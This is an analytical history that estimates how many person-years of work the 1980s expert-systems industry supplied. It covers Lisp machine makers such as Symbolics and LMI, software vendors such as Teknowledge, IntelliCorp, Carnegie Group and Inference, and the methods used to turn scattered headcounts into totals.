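# How many people worked in the expert-systems industry of the 1980s, and how much of their work was AI research

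## What the industry was and how its workforce can be counted

The expert-systems industry was a group of mostly young, mostly American companies that sold artificial intelligence to businesses and governments in the 1980s. An expert system is a program that gives advice or makes decisions in one narrow field, using knowledge its builders took from human specialists. Some companies sold finished systems, while others sold software for building them or special computers to run them on. Large corporations bought these products and hired their own staff to use them. Most of the excitement had gone by the early 1990s. No single source records how many people had worked in the industry or for how long.

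Some forecasts of general AI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, measure past effort toward it in researcher-years. If the 1980s industry supplied many thousands of those years, past progress seems to have taken much more work than if it supplied hardly any.

### Rules, shells and Lisp machines

The standard example of an expert system is MYCIN, a program that Stanford University researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives one of the program's rules for identifying an unknown organism from a patient's sample. Under this rule, if the organism is negative on the Gram stain (a dye test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it lives without oxygen), there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

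The 0.6 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The three conditions together are only as certain as the least certain of them, so a doctor's doubt about the oxygen test weakens the conclusion. MYCIN works backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collects every rule with a conclusion about the organism's identity and tests each rule's conditions. If a fact is missing, it tries other rules that could supply it, and if those fail, it asks the doctor. The system grew to about 500 rules.

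A knowledge engineer had to get each rule from a specialist. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a history of the period in Communications of the ACM, the engineer interviewed the specialist, drafted rules, ran them on test cases, traced each mistake back through the chain of rules and returned to the specialist for a correction. This was slow, and Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, names acquiring and representing the knowledge as the major cost of developing an expert system. Much of this labour took place on the customer's premises rather than at the best-remembered companies, which makes the workers harder to count.

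MYCIN's developers had kept its medical rules separate from the program that reasoned with them. In the autumn of 1974 van Melle tested this separation by writing rules for a different subject, a car's horn circuit, from a 1975 Pontiac service manual, and fifteen rules were enough. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* recounts how this led to EMYCIN, for "Essential MYCIN", which was MYCIN without the medical rules. Companies soon sold similar programs, called shells, which included the reasoning program and editing software but no knowledge, so that buyers could add their own. Teknowledge charged $12,000 for its M.1 shell and IntelliCorp $60,000 for KEE, according to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis that draws on press archives and more than twenty interviews.

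A Lisp machine was a workstation designed to run programs in Lisp, then the main language of AI research. Lisp let programmers test changes at once, without recompiling, and treat rules as data that other parts of the program could read and edit. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains that MYCIN's developers cared more about saving days of development than seconds of running time. But Lisp programs were big, and ordinary computers ran them badly. Researchers at MIT's AI laboratory had a prototype of a dedicated machine by 1974, and from 1980 two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), set out to sell descendants of it. LMI's first models cost $100,000 each.

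### Boom and slump

Alex Jacobson and Chuck Williams founded Inference near Los Angeles in 1979. Symbolics, LMI and IntelliGenetics, which later became IntelliCorp, followed in 1980, then Teknowledge in 1981 and Carnegie Group in 1983. The trade came to call Inference, IntelliCorp, Teknowledge and Carnegie Group the Gang of Four. By the end of 1984, other companies were selling Lisp for ordinary computers (Gold Hill, Lucid) and ready-made expert systems for financial advice (Applied Expert Systems, Palladian). All of them could cite Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which claimed that XCON, its expert system for configuring computer orders, and a related program saved it more than $40 million a year. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national programme to build intelligent computers, frightened American politicians into spending. IntelliGenetics sold shares to the public in December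 1983, Symbolics in November 1984, and Teknowledge in March 1986, at 81 times its annualized operating earnings.

LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. The government was losing interest in funding AI projects, and general-purpose workstations from Sun and others had become good and cheap enough to replace Lisp machines. Symbolics laid people off. Teknowledge lost $10 million in 1988 on revenue of $14 million and merged with a maker of factory systems, and Palladian closed in May 1989. Several of the surviving companies relied on consulting. At Inference, the consulting unit brought in most of the revenue and all of the profit between 1988 and 1990. Even before the downturn, services made up half of Teknowledge's sales in late 1985, and custom work made up 90% of Carnegie Group's revenue in 1986. Phillips points out that a consulting firm can increase its revenue only by hiring more people,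 so a dollar of sales at these companies represents more labour than a dollar at an ordinary software publisher.

### Four layers of workforce

The workforce is easiest to handle in four layers, divided by employer, because different employers left different kinds of record.

The Lisp machine makers were Symbolics, LMI, and divisions of Texas Instruments and Xerox. They employed factory workers as well as designers. Symbolics, for example, designed its computers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and manufactured them in Los Angeles. The software vendors were the Gang of Four and dozens of smaller companies that sold shells, Lisp or finished applications.

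In-house groups were staff at companies in other businesses who built expert systems for their own employer. Senator lists IBM, DEC, Texas Instruments, General Electric and General Motors among the firms that did this. This layer also includes people from general consultancies who helped them, such as Arthur D. Little with its AI centre. It is probably the hardest layer to count, since an AI group inside a car manufacturer doesn't issue a prospectus or file accounts. One of the few hard figures is from DEC, which had 59 technical staff assigned to maintaining its internal expert systems in 1989, not counting anyone who was building new ones.

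Commercial research laboratories make up the last layer. Schlumberger, the oilfield services company, had an AI laboratory, and a group of American corporations set up the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. University departments and government agencies fall outside the industry, although they trained many of its workers and provided much of its funding.

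The layers overlap, so the same person can easily be counted twice. When Inference built a credit-authorization system for American Express, its engineers were on Inference's payroll but could also appear in a description of the American Express project. The sensible rule is to count people under the employer that paid them, which puts a vendor's consultants with the vendor. Texas Instruments is harder to classify because it made Lisp machines, sold knowledge-engineering services from 1985, built systems for itself, and held stakes in both LMI and Carnegie Group. A figure for "AI staff at Texas Instruments" could therefore cover three layers. Some founders were also professors. Randall Davis taught at MIT, helped to found Teknowledge and later served as technical adviser to Applied Expert Systems.

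People also moved between firms, so adding up everyone each firm ever employed would count some people more than once. Programmers whom Symbolics laid off in 1983 helped start Lucid, and the LMI team behind a process-control product left in 1986 to found Gensym.

### From headcount to person-years

Headcount is the number of people a firm employs on a given date, whatever their job. Peak headcount is the highest headcount the firm ever reached. A person-year is one person's full-time work for one year. Effort in person-years is the average headcount over a period multiplied by the length of the period in years.

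A firm that grows steadily from 100 to 200 staff over a year averages 150 people, so it contributes about 150 person-years. Using the year-end figure of 200 instead gives a total that is a third too high. The error is larger over a firm's whole life cycle. A firm that grows steadily from nothing to 200 people and then shrinks steadily back to nothing, all within eight years, contributes 800 person-years, but multiplying its peak staff by eight years gives 1,600.

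Adding peaks from different years can also overstate the workforce. Suppose one company shrinks from 300 staff to 100 over four years while another grows from 100 to 300 at the same pace. Together they employ 400 people throughout, but their peaks sum to 600, and if the second company hired people the first laid off, that sum counts some people twice. The real industry was somewhat similar, in that LMI was bankrupt by 1987 while Carnegie Group was still adding staff in the 1990s.

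The records usually give only one or two headcounts per company. For Gold Hill, Phillips reports 85 employees at an undated peak and 21 just before a cut in March 1990, and the numbers in between have to be guessed. The simplest assumption is steady growth and steady decline, but firms in trouble tend to lay off many people at once, and the timing of one large layoff can change a small company's total by dozens of person-years.

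The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a guide for national statistical offices on measuring research and development, gives three ways of taking a headcount: everyone present on one date, the average over the year, or everyone who worked at any point in the year. Its preferred method is a single date, ideally the same one for every employer, and it warns that the last method risks double counting. For example, if a firm has 100 posts and 30 people leave and are replaced during the year, 130 people have worked there but have done only 100 person-years of work. Adding headcounts across employers has a similar flaw because it counts jobs, not people. Under the manual's convention, nobody can count as more than one full-time equivalent in a year, however many employers list them.

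Full-time equivalents matter most for in-house groups, where many people built expert systems alongside another job. An engineer who spent a month with a shell on a personal computer should not be counted the same as a knowledge engineer at Teknowledge. A person's full-time equivalent for a year is the hours they spent on the work divided by the hours in a normal working year. In one of the OECD's examples, an employee who gives 40% of the working week to research for six months counts as 0.2. If 500 employees of a corporation each spent a tenth of the year building expert systems, they supplied 50 person-years. The manual advises checking whether contributions smaller than a tenth of a year, or about 20 working days, are significant enough to include. Its rules are for research and development, which much expert-systems work was not, but the same calculation works for any kind of work.

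Official occupational statistics don't appear to offer an easy way to count these workers. In 1985 they would probably have grouped knowledge engineers with other programmers and systems analysts. Job titles are not much help either, because by 1984, according to Communications of the ACM, a few months of AI experience was enough to get a well-paid job.

### Figures in circulation

Histories of the boom mostly repeat totals in money rather than numbers of workers. Senator puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone, calling this the typical estimate but citing no source. Phillips, relying on *Business Week*, gives expert-systems sales in the same year as $74 million. Investment can include what corporations spent on their own staff, so the two figures measure different things, but they differ by a factor of more than thirteen, which is too much to narrow down the size of the workforce.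 Phillips also found that reputable magazines gave very different estimates of the AI industry's size in a single year, and offers an averaged series only as a rough gauge.

Published headcounts can be even more misleading. According to Communications of the ACM, Douglas Lenat received 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC, starting in 1983, for Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge in a form computers could use. Cyc stayed at MCC until 1994, and 400 people working for those eleven years would total 4,400 person-years. That is more than double the 2,000 that Lenat thought an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would need, and Cyc was still unfinished when it left MCC. The figure of 400 more likely covers the whole consortium, which had other projects. Including it in a count of AI workers would mistakenly add thousands of person-years.

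Software Memories' *AI memories*, written by an analyst who covered the vendors from 1981, describes a much smaller industry. It says the expert-systems business "never grew to be very large" and drew more attention than it deserved. The analyst, who admits to having steered people into money-losing investments in three of the vendors, has no obvious reason to play them down. But this judgement is about the companies and their sales, and doesn't show how many people were writing rules inside the banks, airlines and manufacturers that bought the software.

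## Company records of the Lisp machine makers

Symbolics probably employed most of the people who made Lisp machines, and it published its headcount often enough to allow an estimate for each year. LMI left one usable figure. Texas Instruments (TI) and Xerox, which also made many other products, seem to have published no headcounts for their Lisp machine staff.

### Symbolics from 1980 to 1993

Symbolics incorporated in April 1980 with about 20 founders. *Symbolics, Inc*, an MIT student paper by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues that draws on interviews with former executives, counts 21. Dan Weinreb, a programmer and one of the founders, names 20 in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*. Russell Noftsker, the principal founder, names 22, including a lawyer who joined the staff only in 1983. He writes in *User:Russell Noftsker* that the company had settled employment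 terms with the 19 active founders by June 1981, when its first venture capital arrived. So probably no more than 20 founders worked there in the first year.

Phillips reports that Symbolics had 300 employees by the beginning of 1984. A technical summary from October 1985 puts the workforce at over 650 (Symbolics 1985), and a fact sheet from May 1986 lists 800 employees (Symbolics 1986). An online history, History of CG's *Symbolics Graphics Division*, therefore mistakenly gives the October 1985 figure as the company's peak.

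Symbolics employed more than 800 people at its peak. The trade news service Tech Monitor reported that the company was laying off 160 people, 17% of its workforce, which implies about 940 employees before the cut (914 to 970, allowing for rounding in the percentage). The report is undated, but it mentions a loss of $18.1 million in the first fiscal quarter and a smaller loss expected in the second. Those losses fit fiscal 1987, whose second quarter ended around New Year. An IEEE news article that Horton (1988), in *Re*, reposted to the Usenet discussion network gives the loss for that whole year as over $25 million.

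Noftsker's recollection of "close to 1,000 employees" agrees well with 940. Graylin and colleagues give a figure of more than 1,000, without a date or source. Their figure could still be right, because the first-quarter loss included special charges that may have covered an earlier round of layoffs.

In January 1988, Tech Monitor put Symbolics' workforce at approximately 730 and reported a further cut of about 10%. A new chief executive, Jay Wurts, then reduced it to 450. Phillips places this reduction after Wurts took over in 1988 but cites a *Forbes* article from October 1989, so the company may not have reached 450 until well into 1989. There is no headcount for the years between then and January 1993, when Symbolics filed for bankruptcy.

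Joining these figures with straight lines gives an estimate for each year. For example, a line from 300 in January 1984 to 650 in October 1985 passes through about 495 at the end of December 1984, so the average for 1984 is just under 400. The two January layoffs count as sudden drops. After 1988, the estimate is based on an assumed steady decline from 450 to zero at the bankruptcy filing.

| Year | Headcounts on record or derived | Estimated person-years |
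|---|---|---|
| 1980 (from April) | about 20 founders | 15 |
| 1981 | about 20 in June | 35 |
| 1982 | none | 130 |
| 1983 | none | 245 |
| 1984 | 300 in January | 395 |
| 1985 | over 650 in October | 595 |
| 1986 | 800 in May, about 940 in December | 820 |
| 1987 | about 780 after the January layoff, 730 in December | 755 |
| 1988 | about 660 after the January layoff, 450 in December | 555 |
| 1989–1992 | none | 920 |
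| Total | | about 4,500 |

The early gap has a limited effect on the total. Symbolics was short of cash in November 1982 and its new machine was months late, so it probably did most of its hiring in 1983. If the workforce grew by a constant percentage from mid-1981 to the start of 1984, rather than by a constant number of people, the total falls by about 140 person-years. A brief peak of 1,000 employees in autumn 1986 would add only about 30.

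The years after 1988 add more uncertainty. If Symbolics shrank to 150 people by the end of 1989 and then dwindled, the total falls by a further 390 person-years. If it didn't get down to 450 until late 1989 and stayed at that size through 1990, the total rises by more than 500. The second case is believable, since Phillips says the company began to show profits again around then. The total therefore ranges from roughly 3,900 to 5,000 person-years.

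### Lisp Machines Inc.

Phillips gives LMI's headcount as 170 in 1985. The company can't have been near that size for long, since it sold about a dozen machines in its first year and had sold only 23 by the end of 1983, all built by hand. Outside investors put in money after that.

If LMI had 20 employees at the end of 1983 and had averaged 10 since mid-1980, that period accounts for 35 person-years. Growing from 20 to 170 by the middle of 1985 adds about 143, and staying at 170 for a year adds another 170. A steady decline to zero over the nine months before the bankruptcy adds 64. The total is about 410 person-years.

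Only the 170 comes from a record. If LMI had instead grown steadily from its founding, the total would be about 660. If it had begun to shrink right after mid-1985, the total would be about 330. LMI raised $18.1 million in November 1985 and could have spent some of it on hiring, so its headcount may have peaked above 170. But even 660 is less than Symbolics' total for 1986 alone.

### Texas Instruments and Xerox

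TI introduced its Explorer Lisp machine in 1984 and discontinued it early in 1991. Xerox released two cheaper machines in 1985. In 1988 it moved its AI business into a new company, Envos, which it shut down the next year. There is no known count of the people who worked on either company's Lisp machines, though one may survive in company archives.

TI's accounts don't help much, because the results described in Tech Monitor's *Texas Instruments 1987 net sales declined moderately* combine AI with industrial automation. The article also reports losses on contract manufacturing after the bankruptcy of a major customer, which it says was presumably LMI. If so, some of the factory workers who made LMI's products were on TI's payroll and would not be among LMI's 170.

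The best available way to estimate the Lisp machine staff at TI and Xerox is to compare their market shares with LMI's. In 1986 TI had 12% of the Lisp machine market and Xerox 9%, close to LMI's 13%, so they may have needed similar numbers of people, perhaps 150 at TI and 100 at Xerox. That comes to about 1,050 person-years over seven years at TI and 450 over four and a half years at Xerox.

These are guesses and could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. TI started from a design licensed from LMI, and both companies already had factories and sales forces, so a separate staff may have been small. But TI could afford to sell machines at a loss, so its sales may understate the labour behind them. It also designed its own Lisp chip, and by 1988 the IEEE article ranked it as the second-biggest supplier.

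The total for all four makers is about 6,400 person-years, with a range of roughly 5,000 to 8,700. Symbolics accounts for about 70% of the central figure. The total excludes a few smaller makers, which together held 8% of the market.

### Who designed, built and sold the machines

The only full staff lists with job descriptions seem to be those of Symbolics' founders. Weinreb names 20 people, of whom 16 (80%) were engineers or programmers. The other four ran the company, its finances or its marketing.

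It can't have stayed so high once the company had a factory and dozens of sales offices. Symbolics reported 35 offices worldwide in 1985 and 27 in the United States in 1986. It also ran an education department that taught customers to use the machines.

Location is only a rough guide to who did what, and counting all Cambridge staff as designers and all California staff as factory workers would misclassify some engineers. The manufacturing group in California, which settled in Chatsworth, also did production engineering, and Phillips credits it with at least one redesign of the main machine. Three of the founders were hardware engineers in California.

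The 1986 fact sheet breaks down the company's floor space but not its 800 employees. Research and development had 80,000 square feet, manufacturing 90,000, headquarters 62,000 and training 23,000. Research and development therefore had 31% of the space outside the sales offices. If each of the 27 American offices had about six people, roughly 640 worked elsewhere. If those 640 were spread in proportion to floor space, about 200 of them, or a quarter of the company, worked in research and development. The true share could be higher, because a factory usually needs more room per person than an office, or lower, because some of the research space presumably held computers.

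Spending gives a second estimate. Graylin and colleagues, citing a business magazine, say that Symbolics spent twice the industry average on research and development in 1987, but they don't give the average. If it was about a tenth of sales, Symbolics spent around $20 million. At an assumed cost of $100,000 a year per engineer, including equipment and overheads, that would pay for 200 people, again about a quarter of the workforce. The agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence, because both depend on assumed numbers.

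Some technical staff worked outside research and development. Services rose from 11% of revenue in fiscal 1986 to 31% in fiscal 1988, and when the company announced its cuts in January 1988, it said it would add people in customer service. The technical share should include consultants who wrote programs for customers, but not trainers or repair staff. Allowing for these consultants, a reasonable range for that share is 20% to 35%.

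A quarter of Symbolics' 4,500 person-years is about 1,100 technical person-years, with a range of roughly 800 to 1,750. LMI's share may have been somewhat higher, since it was smaller and had a software team selling an expert system for process control, but there is no breakdown to check. Applying a quarter to all four makers gives about 1,600 technical person-years.

Much of this technical work had little to do with AI. Symbolics' engineers designed their own monitors and laser printers, and wrote an email system and a window system. David Moon, one of the founders, told Graylin and colleagues that Symbolics had wasted a lot of time on early versions of things that others soon did better and more cheaply. A graphics division in Los Angeles made animation software and video hardware. History of CG names about ten of the division's early engineers and artists. It also says that as many as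 50 people worked on the short film *Stanley and Stella*, but some came from an outside production company, so that figure can't be used as the division's size.

Symbolics also did not hire many working AI researchers when it started. Phillips writes that fourteen programmers from MIT's AI laboratory joined, and Noftsker counts twelve founders as affiliates or alumni of the laboratory. Weinreb says the company hired only four full-time people and one part-time person from it. These counts are compatible if most of the others had already left the laboratory for other jobs, as Weinreb had.

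### Whether Symbolics was an AI company

Noftsker told Graylin and colleagues that Symbolics was always a workstation company and "never an AI company". Harvey Newquist, who edited the trade publication *AI Trends*, told them Symbolics was "the preeminent AI company".

Noftsker's account doesn't match what Symbolics said when it was selling computers. *LM 2 Product Annoucement* (1980) describes a machine "specialized for artificial intelligence" and for developing large programs, and it lists Noftsker as one of the people to contact. The 1986 fact sheet also presents the computers as a way to use AI. By the late 1990s, when Noftsker was interviewed, the AI label had become an embarrassment in the computer business, so as a former chief executive he had a reason to play it down.

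Still, Noftsker had a point about the product. The 1985 technical summary lists 19 typical uses for the machines, including animation, chip design and financial analysis as well as expert systems. Weinreb recalls that Symbolics put a lot of work into tools for Fortran, C and Ada programmers but never advertised them.

The company could also apply the AI label rather loosely. In 1986 Symbolics publicized a program that helped a motor-racing team study data from its car's sensors, and linked the program to the technology behind expert systems. The program, written in 21 days, only displayed the data. The team might later add advice on how to set up the car.

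The count depends heavily on whether Symbolics is classed as an AI company or a workstation company. Counting its whole payroll as AI labour adds about 4,500 person-years, including the work of assemblers and salespeople. If it was a workstation company with AI customers, its employees belong in the count no more than the staff of Sun, whose workstations also ran Lisp. Only a small group would remain, such as the people who wrote Joshua, the Symbolics language for building expert systems. The same reasoning would remove most of the TI and Xerox staff who worked on Lisp machines, reducing the total for the whole layer from 6,400 person-years to perhaps a few hundred.

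According to Weinreb, many of Symbolics's sales depended on the promise of expert systems, so its workforce rose and fell with that industry and seems to belong in the industry's total. But the people who assembled circuit boards in Chatsworth were not doing AI work in any useful sense. The company's technical staff, at about 1,100 person-years, are better treated as an upper limit on its AI work. Whether designing a Lisp machine was itself AI research is a separate question.

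Symbolics had good reasons to publish its total headcount, because it wanted to look big in 1986 and thrifty in 1988. It had much less reason to tell outsiders how many of those people were programmers. As a result, the total for Symbolics is probably right to within about 15%, but the high estimate of its technical work is more than double the low one. An internal telephone directory from 1986 with job titles would narrow that range more than further press releases would.

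## Company records and founders' testimony from the software firms

The software vendors had no factories, so programmers and knowledge engineers probably made up a larger share of their staff than at Symbolics. But there were dozens of these firms and most were private, so their employees are harder to count. Headcounts exist for three of the Gang of Four and for three smaller companies, often because a journalist was reporting a layoff or a takeover.

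### The Gang of Four

In an August brochure, Teknowledge (1981) advertised "a staff of 20 noted Knowledge Engineering experts". The company also had 20 founders, several of whom worked elsewhere. The brochure offered managers a one-day briefing by two speakers who had other jobs. Edward Feigenbaum directed a laboratory of 50 computer scientists at Stanford, and Frederick Hayes-Roth worked at the Rand Corporation, a research institute. Teknowledge probably had the equivalent of fewer than ten full-time staff that summer.

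Teknowledge was much bigger by the time it ran into trouble. Tech Monitor reported that it was cutting 60 of its 200 jobs and closing its direct sales operation, after losing $6.7 million in its second quarter on sales of $3.8 million. The article is undated, but the cuts can be dated to early 1988 from the company's accounts. Tech Monitor also reported sales of about $20.5 million for a year ending on 30 June. This was almost certainly the year to June 1987, because Phillips gives revenue of only $14 million for 1988. Sales in the loss-making quarter were 31% lower than a year before, when they must have been about $5.5 million. That fits the average of $5.1 million a quarter in the year to June 1987, so the loss-making quarter ended in December 1987.

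IntelliCorp also had 200 employees before it laid off 30 of them, according to Dinger's *IntelliCorp, Inc*, a company history. Dinger places the layoff after six consecutive losing quarters and mentions sales of $20 million in 1987, so it probably happened late that year or early in 1988. In 1991 the company dismissed about 50 people, a quarter of its staff, so it must have grown back to around 200. Some of the new staff came from MegaKnowledge, a small toolmaker that IntelliCorp bought in 1990, and Tech Monitor reported that all of MegaKnowledge's employees joined IntelliCorp. Until 1986, some of IntelliCorp's employees worked in its original business, which sold software for analysing DNA.

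Phillips reports that Carnegie Group had 175 employees in 1992 and 300 in 1998, when the British company Logica bought it. The 1992 figure probably predates a layoff later that year, when Carnegie lost its defence work and cut a fifth of its staff, leaving about 140. There is no known headcount from the 1980s.

There is no 1980s headcount for Inference either. Its 1995 share prospectus should contain a headcount, but by then the company was selling software for call centres. The best evidence of its earlier size is in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), which transcribes a meeting where founders and early employees described their companies. Brad Allen, who helped build Inference's shell, ART, recalled that the company was bringing in about $1 million a month within a few months of ART's launch in 1984. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp both took in roughly $100,000 per employee in 1987.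 At that rate, Inference would have had about 120 people. Allen's figure may be too high, because it implies that Inference was selling more than IntelliCorp, which took in about $9 million in 1985.

### The smaller vendors

In March 1990 Gold Hill laid off 11 of its remaining 21 employees. AICorp had 140 employees that spring, including those of 1st Class, a newly acquired vendor of cheap shells. Many of the 140 did not work on expert systems. AICorp was founded in 1975, and its main product was Intellect, a program that let people question a database in ordinary English. The company did not begin shipping a shell until 1988.

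No headcounts are known for Aion, Neuron Data, Lucid, Syntelligence, Applied Expert Systems or Palladian, but there are sales figures for all of them except Neuron Data. According to Phillips, Palladian took in about $3 million a year, Lucid $5 million at best, and Applied Expert Systems $8–9 million before it lost its main client. Peter Hart, a founder of Syntelligence, told the Computer History Museum that the company's sales reached between $10 million and $20 million. The moderator at the meeting read out notes that put Aion's early sales at $3–5 million.

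At $100,000 per employee, those sales would support about 85 people at Applied Expert Systems, 50 at Lucid, 30 at Palladian, 150 at Syntelligence and 40 at Aion. This method underestimates the staff of firms that were paying salaries from investors' money. Palladian had raised more than $20 million by August 1987, three years after it started. If it spent most of that, it could have employed about 70 people.

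| Firm | Date | Headcount | Peak or after cuts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teknowledge | August 1981 | 20 | neither; founders, several part-time | Teknowledge |
| Teknowledge | early 1988 | 200, then 140 | near peak, then after cuts | Tech Monitor |
| IntelliCorp | late 1987 or early 1988 | 200, then 170 | near peak, then after cuts | Dinger |
| IntelliCorp | 1991 | about 200, then 150 | second peak, then after cuts | Dinger |
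| Carnegie Group | 1992 | 175 | probably just before cuts | Phillips |
| Carnegie Group | 1998 | 300 | peak, but long after the boom | Phillips |
| Inference | about 1985 | about 120 | neither; estimated from recalled sales | Computer History Museum |
| Gold Hill | undated | 85 | peak | Phillips |
| Gold Hill | March 1990 | 21, then 10 | both after earlier shrinkage | Phillips |
| AICorp and 1st Class | spring 1990 | 140 | neither; just after a takeover | Phillips |

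### Person-years at the Gang of Four

These figures are enough for rough totals through the end of 1992, where the Symbolics estimate also stops. If Teknowledge grew steadily from 10 full-time staff at the start of 1982 to 200 at the start of 1988, it averaged 105 people over six years, or 630 person-years. A decline from 140 to 100 during 1988 adds 120. Teknowledge merged with a maker of factory systems around the end of that year, and the number of people who kept working on expert systems is a guess. An average of 75 people from 1989 through 1992 would add 300 person-years.

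IntelliCorp took in little more than $100,000 in 1982 and lost over $500,000, so it can't have employed many more than ten people. Growth from about ten employees to 200 at the end of 1987 gives 525 person-years. The slow recovery from 170 to 200 by early 1991 adds about 600, and a decline from 150 to 100 by the end of 1992 adds about 220.

| Firm | Estimated person-years to 1992 | Range |
|---|---|---|
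| Teknowledge | 1,050 | 750–1,200 |
| IntelliCorp | 1,350 | 1,250–1,450 |
| Carnegie Group | 900 | 800–1,200 |
| Inference | 1,000 | 650–1,650 |
| Total | 4,300 | 3,500–5,500 |

The low figure for Teknowledge covers only the period up to the merger. The estimate for Carnegie Group assumes steady growth from 1983 to 1992, and its high figure assumes that the company already had 150 staff by 1987. The estimate for Inference is the least certain of the four because its range depends on whether the company levelled off at 80 people or 200.

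On these assumptions, the Gang of Four together employed about 600 people at the end of 1987. Symbolics alone had 730.

### Testing the founders' memories

Allen's figure for Inference can't be checked directly, but other claims from the same meeting can be checked against documents from the time. Denny Brown, who joined Teknowledge in January 1982, told the Computer History Museum that the company took in about $25 million a year between 1984 and 1986. Its sales in the year to June 1987 were $20.5 million, so Brown's figure is probably at least a fifth too high. Brown also said he had not been senior enough to know the company's finances.

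Mark Fox, a founder of Carnegie Group, remembered that it grew to 300 people, which agrees with Phillips. But he thought the company had sold for about $15 million, while Logica announced a price of $35 million. He also said Carnegie's first outside chief executive was removed in 1985, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported the resignation in February 1987.

Peter Friedland, a founder of IntelliCorp, gave more accurate testimony because he had brought company papers with him. His sales figures, which rise from $2 million in 1984 to a peak of about $20 million a few years later, are close to those in Dinger and Phillips. He was less reliable from memory. Friedland, who had left for NASA in 1987, recalled that IntelliCorp kept growing slowly until about 1992, but it lost $14.8 million in the year to June 1991.

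The founders therefore seem to remember their companies' sizes better than the dates, which matter just as much for calculating person-years. Fox mentioned Carnegie's 300 employees straight after describing the company's recovery in the 1980s. A reader who assumed that Carnegie had 300 employees from 1987 to 1992 would count 1,800 person-years for those six years, when the likelier figure is about 750.

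The meeting also left out companies that had nobody in the room. When Paul Harmon, who published a newsletter on expert systems, suggested adding Gold Hill, the moderator replied, "There's nobody here to represent them, so they're gone." The meeting also passed over AICorp because hardly anyone present knew anything about it, although investors had valued it at $80 million when it sold shares in 1990. Phillips covers both firms but has no profile of Syntelligence.

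Survivorship bias affects these records, because the companies that left them are not typical of all the companies that existed. Press reports have a similar bias, since a company had to be fairly large for its layoffs to make the news, and a firm with a dozen employees could close without anyone printing its headcount. The average headcount of the firms in the table will therefore overstate the size of the others.

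### How many other vendors there were

Phillips says only that there were dozens of expert-systems companies. The thesis and the museum's transcripts together name about twenty American firms that sold shells, Lisp or finished expert systems. The count excludes Advanced Decision Systems, which was funded mainly by research contracts and belongs with the laboratories. Twenty is a minimum, since both sources mainly cover the better-known companies.

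Trade directories list more firms, but many of those firms were in other businesses. *1986 Whos Who in AI* (1986) covers robotics, voice recognition, machine vision and supercomputers as well as expert systems, so a count of all its entries would be much too high for expert-systems firms alone. Harmon told the museum's meeting that he could dig out a list of all the tool vendors, which would be a better guide to their number.

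The simplest estimate for a firm with no recorded headcount is the median of the firms that have one. The highest headcounts from the boom years and just after are 85 for Gold Hill, 140 for AICorp and 1st Class combined, 175 for Carnegie Group, and 200 each for Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which gives a median of 175. If a typical vendor grew steadily to that peak and shrank steadily back to nothing over six years, it contributed 525 person-years, or three for each employee at the peak.

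Most of the vendors can't have reached the median peak of 175 employees. Sixty vendors of that size would have had 10,500 people at their peaks. At $100,000 per employee, they would have needed sales of more than $1 billion a year, about fourteen times the whole expert-systems market in 1985. The median is based on only five figures, and three of them come from the Gang of Four, which were famous partly because they were large.

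A better assumption is that there were a few medium-sized vendors and many tiny ones. Among the smaller firms with a headcount or a sales figure, the middle of the range is about 70 people, if AICorp and 1st Class count as two firms of 70 and Palladian had 70. Other companies were much smaller. Aldo Ventures, for example, was Avron Barr, one of Teknowledge's founders, working as an independent consultant. The second estimate in the table below uses a peak of 70 people for ten of the missing vendors and a guessed peak of 15 for each of the others.

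| Vendors without a headcount | Person-years if all peaked at 175 | Person-years if ten peaked at 70 and the rest at 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15,750 | 3,000 |
| 60 | 31,500 | 4,350 |
| 100 | 52,500 | 6,150 |

In the second estimate, raising the number of missing vendors from 30 to 100 only doubles the total, because the added vendors are so small. Their typical size affects the total about as much as their number does. With 60 vendors, raising the guess for typical size from 15 people to 30 adds 2,250 person-years.

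A new vendor didn't always add its whole staff to the industry's workforce, because some of them could come from existing vendors. In 1987 Teknowledge fired Barry Plotkin, who ran its custom applications group. Plotkin started another vendor, Coherent Thought, and Brown left Teknowledge to join it. It closed in 1990.

Sixty missing vendors seems a reasonable middle figure for "dozens". Gold Hill adds about 325 person-years, if it reached its peak at the end of 1986. AICorp and 1st Class together add about the same, counting from 1988 and assuming that half the staff worked on Intellect. With the Gang of Four included, the total for software vendors is about 9,300 person-years, with a range of roughly 7,000 to 12,500. The central figure is higher than the 6,400 for the Lisp machine makers, but nearly half of it comes from firms that left no headcount figures.

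### What the staff did

Teknowledge began by selling courses. Brown recalled a one-day briefing for executives, a one-week overview, a five-week intensive course and a six-month training programme, which at one point had 24 people from all over the world. These trainees were customers, so they shouldn't be counted as Teknowledge staff.

Teknowledge later reorganized into three units. One sold products and training, another built custom applications for large companies, and the third did research and development for the government. Custom applications became the largest source of revenue. In late 1985, services made up half of the company's sales and software only a quarter. The government unit was probably small, since Teknowledge later sold its federal systems division for $1.5 million.

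Carnegie Group did even more custom work, which still made up 70% of its revenue in 1990. Fox recalled that many clients had no particular problem to solve and wanted a project to show them how well AI worked in their organization. IntelliCorp tried to teach customers to build their own systems with its shell, KEE. This was harder than it expected, and Phillips found that IntelliCorp's engineers had built, or closely helped to build, most of the successful systems.

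Alain Rappaport, one of Neuron Data's founders, told the Computer History Museum that the company tried to keep services to a minimum because customers understood their own fields better than it did. It sold an expert-system shell for the Macintosh and later for many other computers, and left consulting on it to other firms.

None of these companies seems to have published a breakdown of its staff by job, but the sales mix allows a rough estimate of the technical share. Suppose a company has 100 employees and $10 million in sales, and each engineer on customer projects brings in $150,000. It needs about 33 of these engineers if half its sales come from services, as at Teknowledge, and 60 if 90% come from custom work, as at Carnegie Group in 1986.

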